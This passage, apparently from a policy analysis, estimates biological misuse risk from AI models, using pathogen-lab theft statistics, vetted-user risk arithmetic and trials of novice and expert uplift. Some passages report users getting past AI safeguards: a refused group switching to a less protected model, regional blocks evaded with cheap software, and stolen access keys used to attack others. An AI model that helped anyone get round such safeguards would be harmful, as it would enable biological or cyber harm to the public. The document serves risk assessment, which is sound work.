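If the true rate is r thefts per person-year, the chance of seeing no thefts in T person-years falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", by which the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ T when no events have occurred. Here the upper limit is 3 ÷ 90,000, or 1 theft per 30,000 person-years. At that rate, an average of three thefts would be expected in the decade.

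The calculation assumes that laboratories notice and report every theft. If they report only a share q of them, the limit becomes:

3 ÷ (q × T)

| Share of thefts reported | Upper limit per person-year | Thefts the record allows in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 30,000 | 3 |
| Half | 1 in 15,000 | 6 |
| One in 10 | 1 in 3,000 | 30 |
| One in 100 | 1 in 300 | 300 |

Each row gives an upper limit, and the true number could be zero in all of them. The first row is about right for break-ins. Nobody knows the share for quiet thefts by employees, and counting reports can't rule out the last row.

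As another check, if one in 20 of the 94 reported losses was really a theft, there were about five thefts in the decade. Five may be too many, since the FBI generally found no sign of a crime, but the 94 would not include thefts that left the inventory looking complete.

### How dangerous vetted users would have to be

Suppose a company can give its strongest biology model to 100,000 vetted users or to a billion unvetted ones. If attempts by either group are equally likely to succeed and equally harmful, the two options carry the same total risk when the average vetted user is 10,000 times as likely to attempt harm as the average unvetted user (1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000). A ratio that high seems implausible for vetted users such as hospital virologists.

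But vetted users, with their training and equipment, are likelier to succeed, and they might also do more harm when they do. The difference in intent needed for break-even is:

10,000 ÷ (how many times likelier vetted users are to succeed × how many times worse the harm)

| Vetted users' chance of success | Severity of their harm | Intent needed to match total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 10,000 times as likely |
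| 100 times as high | Same | 100 times as likely |
| 100 times as high | 10 times as severe | 10 times as likely |
| 1,000 times as high | 10 times as severe | Equally likely |

In the last row, vetted users are no more likely than anyone else to intend harm, but as a group they pose as much risk as a billion members of the public. Vetted users might be a thousand times more likely to succeed if they tried, because almost no one in the general public has a laboratory or knows how to work in one.

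Even then, restricting access would be worthwhile on safety grounds, because opening the model to everybody would add the public's risk to that of the vetted users, who would still have it. At break-even the two risks are equal, so restriction halves the total. A lottery for 100,000 places among the billion would cut the risk far more in that last row, because most winners would have no laboratory, but it would give the model to people with little use for it. If a company believes it is near break-even, it should put as much effort into watching its approved customers as into blocking everyone else.

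Leaked accounts change this calculation less than one might expect. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 vetted accounts leak each year, giving 1,000 unapproved people access. People who seek out a stolen account are presumably more dangerous than average. If they are 1,000 times as likely to intend harm, the group would contain about as many people who intend harm as a million ordinary people. That is a thousandth of the number in a billion people, but at least ten times the number among the vetted users, if those users are no more likely than average to intend harm.

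### How AI changes the terms

AI can raise every term in the formula. An AI company can add millions of users, whereas a pathogen laboratory has to build more rooms to expand. Faster research means more experiments and therefore more chances for error. A model that helps experts design new weapons could increase severity. But most experimental evidence concerns the chance of success.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and assumes that there are many weak actors and few powerful ones. The model suggests that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, because small differences in skill multiply along the chain. With fewer steps, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

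Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 experts succeed at each step of an attack 90% of the time, and a million amateurs succeed 30% of the time. If everyone tried a ten-step attack, about 350 experts and six amateurs would succeed. If the attack took only three steps, about 730 experts and 27,000 amateurs would succeed. An AI model that removed steps, or did them for the user, could therefore shift most of the risk from institutions to the public.

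The result depends on which steps AI makes easier. Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one sets the limit, so help with the easy ones adds little. For AI, the obvious candidate for the hardest step is physical laboratory work. Montague (2023) notes Sandberg and Nelson's warning that one unusually hard step might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. Montague also summarises that conclusion as being that the many weak actors together pose most of the danger, which is nearly the reverse of what Sandberg and Nelson's abstract says.

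### Trials with novices

The largest public trial of that step took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a BSL-2 laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, which had no safety classifiers to block their questions. Participants were trained only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI.

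AI made no significant difference to the main result, which was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant. The AI group also got further through the tasks. Of the 22 stages that the team tracked, 21 were reached by more people with AI than without it.

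So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A tenfold uplift from those models is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling is within the range.

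Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching somebody do the work taught them things that text could not. But bad advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's notebooks and transcripts for one task, which began with choosing materials on a computer. The trial had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them finished, so handling skills looked like the obstacle. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

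The higher figure may overstate novices' ability, since people who chose well could also have been better with their hands. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial today could well show more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak barrier. Hong's trial gives this argument some support, because nine untaught people completed the core tasks in eight weeks. But the trial provided a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and it did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

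AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which makes the increase sound slightly larger than it was. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

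On many tests the models did better alone than with a novice's help. On the one set of problems where AI gave no advantage, all the participants had received the key scientific paper in advance, so AI's usual benefit may come in large part from finding the right source. Nearly 90% of those who used AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, which is a reason to doubt that the way companies blocked dangerous questions in 2025 kept out many determined novices.

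### Trials with trained scientists

There is less evidence on experts, and it comes mostly from developers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported two small trials of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons. In one, participants had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked it for 18 mistakes, any of which would make it fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for ten people who had used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the model working alone did about as well as the biologists who used it.

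In the other trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work, but specialists in the field could consistently build largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic described the model as a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities", meaning it adds most to what a person can already do.

Some of the company's own evidence suggests the opposite. More than a dozen experts tested the model separately, and several concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that people may simply fail to spot a model's errors outside their own field. Both findings could be true. If a novice's chance of success rises from one in a million to four in a million, and a virologist's rises from 10% to 15%, the novice has gained more in relative terms, but the virologist's chance has risen by over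 16,000 times as much. Novices probably gain the most knowledge, while trained people are more likely to turn a smaller gain into a result.

These trials tested plans on paper, and no public trial appears to have tested dangerous skills with trained scientists in the laboratory. Surveys of ordinary research suggest that the physical work is an obstacle for trained scientists too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. The trials also came before Mythos 5 and its successors. MCNAIR has urged the company to run more trials with people and to let outsiders assess the risk.

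Misuse outside biology fits the same pattern. In the conventional weapons cases Anthropic described in September 2026, people used Claude to write software for hardware they already had and understood. In hacking, which has no physical step, lone criminals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If robots or contractors take over more of the bench work in biology, lone individuals could become more capable there too.

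A rise in novices' success would not raise the total risk by the same factor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The risk would double if novices accounted for a quarter of it today and nothing else changed (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2), though the forecasters may have reasoned differently. Such forecasts deserve caution because experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of Hong's AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

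### Whether low misuse of pathogens predicts low misuse of AI

The best argument for applying the pathogen record to AI is that the record covers people who had the means to do harm. Thousands of scientists have had access to lethal agents over decades, and hardly any are known to have used them on anyone. Scientists tend to see the danger as small. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions with Swiss researchers from more than 30 institutes, only one of whom had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Most thought the risk was very low compared with other crime and terrorism, and pointed out that research had led to only one large-scale misuse, the anthrax letters.

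The opposing argument is that attacks have been rare because they are hard. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, so past rates would be a poor guide once AI made attacks easier. This is a strong objection to relying on the low rate of attacks by outsiders, most of whom never had a realistic chance of carrying one out. It is weaker against the record of insiders, but many of them also lacked the means. A scientist who can grow a bacterium may not know how to turn it into a weapon, and a model might supply that knowledge.

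The chance that someone intends harm should carry over best from select agent scientists to AI users, but only where the people and their supervision are similar. Select agent scientists each pass a records check and work beside colleagues in a locked building. A drug company's AI users may include anyone the company chooses, asking questions from home. They have also been through less informal screening, because a model account may take a week to get, while access to anthrax takes years of training.

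The number of AI users can't be inferred from the number of people with access to pathogens. At the insider rate of one attack per 216,000 person-years, 9,000 people would produce an attack about every 24 years, and 100,000 would produce one about every two years. A rate that looks reassuring in a small programme may therefore not be reassuring in a large one. These figures are not a forecast, because Ivins had anthrax within reach and most AI users have no pathogen.

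AI already makes rule-breaking short of an attack more visible. In one of the five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed, a group whose request was refused took it to a less protected model (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). A separate 30-day search for activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The five cases show that scientists will get around controls when it is easy, and evading a regional block takes only a few minutes and some cheap software. The cases do not establish intent to harm, so they don't contradict the low rate of attacks by pathogen researchers.

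Of everything in institutions' record with pathogens, their record on leaks applies least to AI. In the eight months that Anthropic covered, hackers stole a company's AI access keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Nothing suggests that the hackers were interested in biology, but thefts like this make institutions' clean record on pathogen leaks nearly useless for judging how secure their AI accounts are.

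Accident rates per experiment should carry over fairly well, but rates per person probably won't if a model lets every scientist run more experiments.

AI companies could eventually replace these comparisons with their own figures. If 100,000 vetted users went a year without misuse, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 33,000 per person-year. Showing that it was below 1 in 216,000 would take about 648,000 person-years without misuse, or six and a half years for the same number of users, assuming the companies caught every case. If their monitoring caught half, it would take 13 years.
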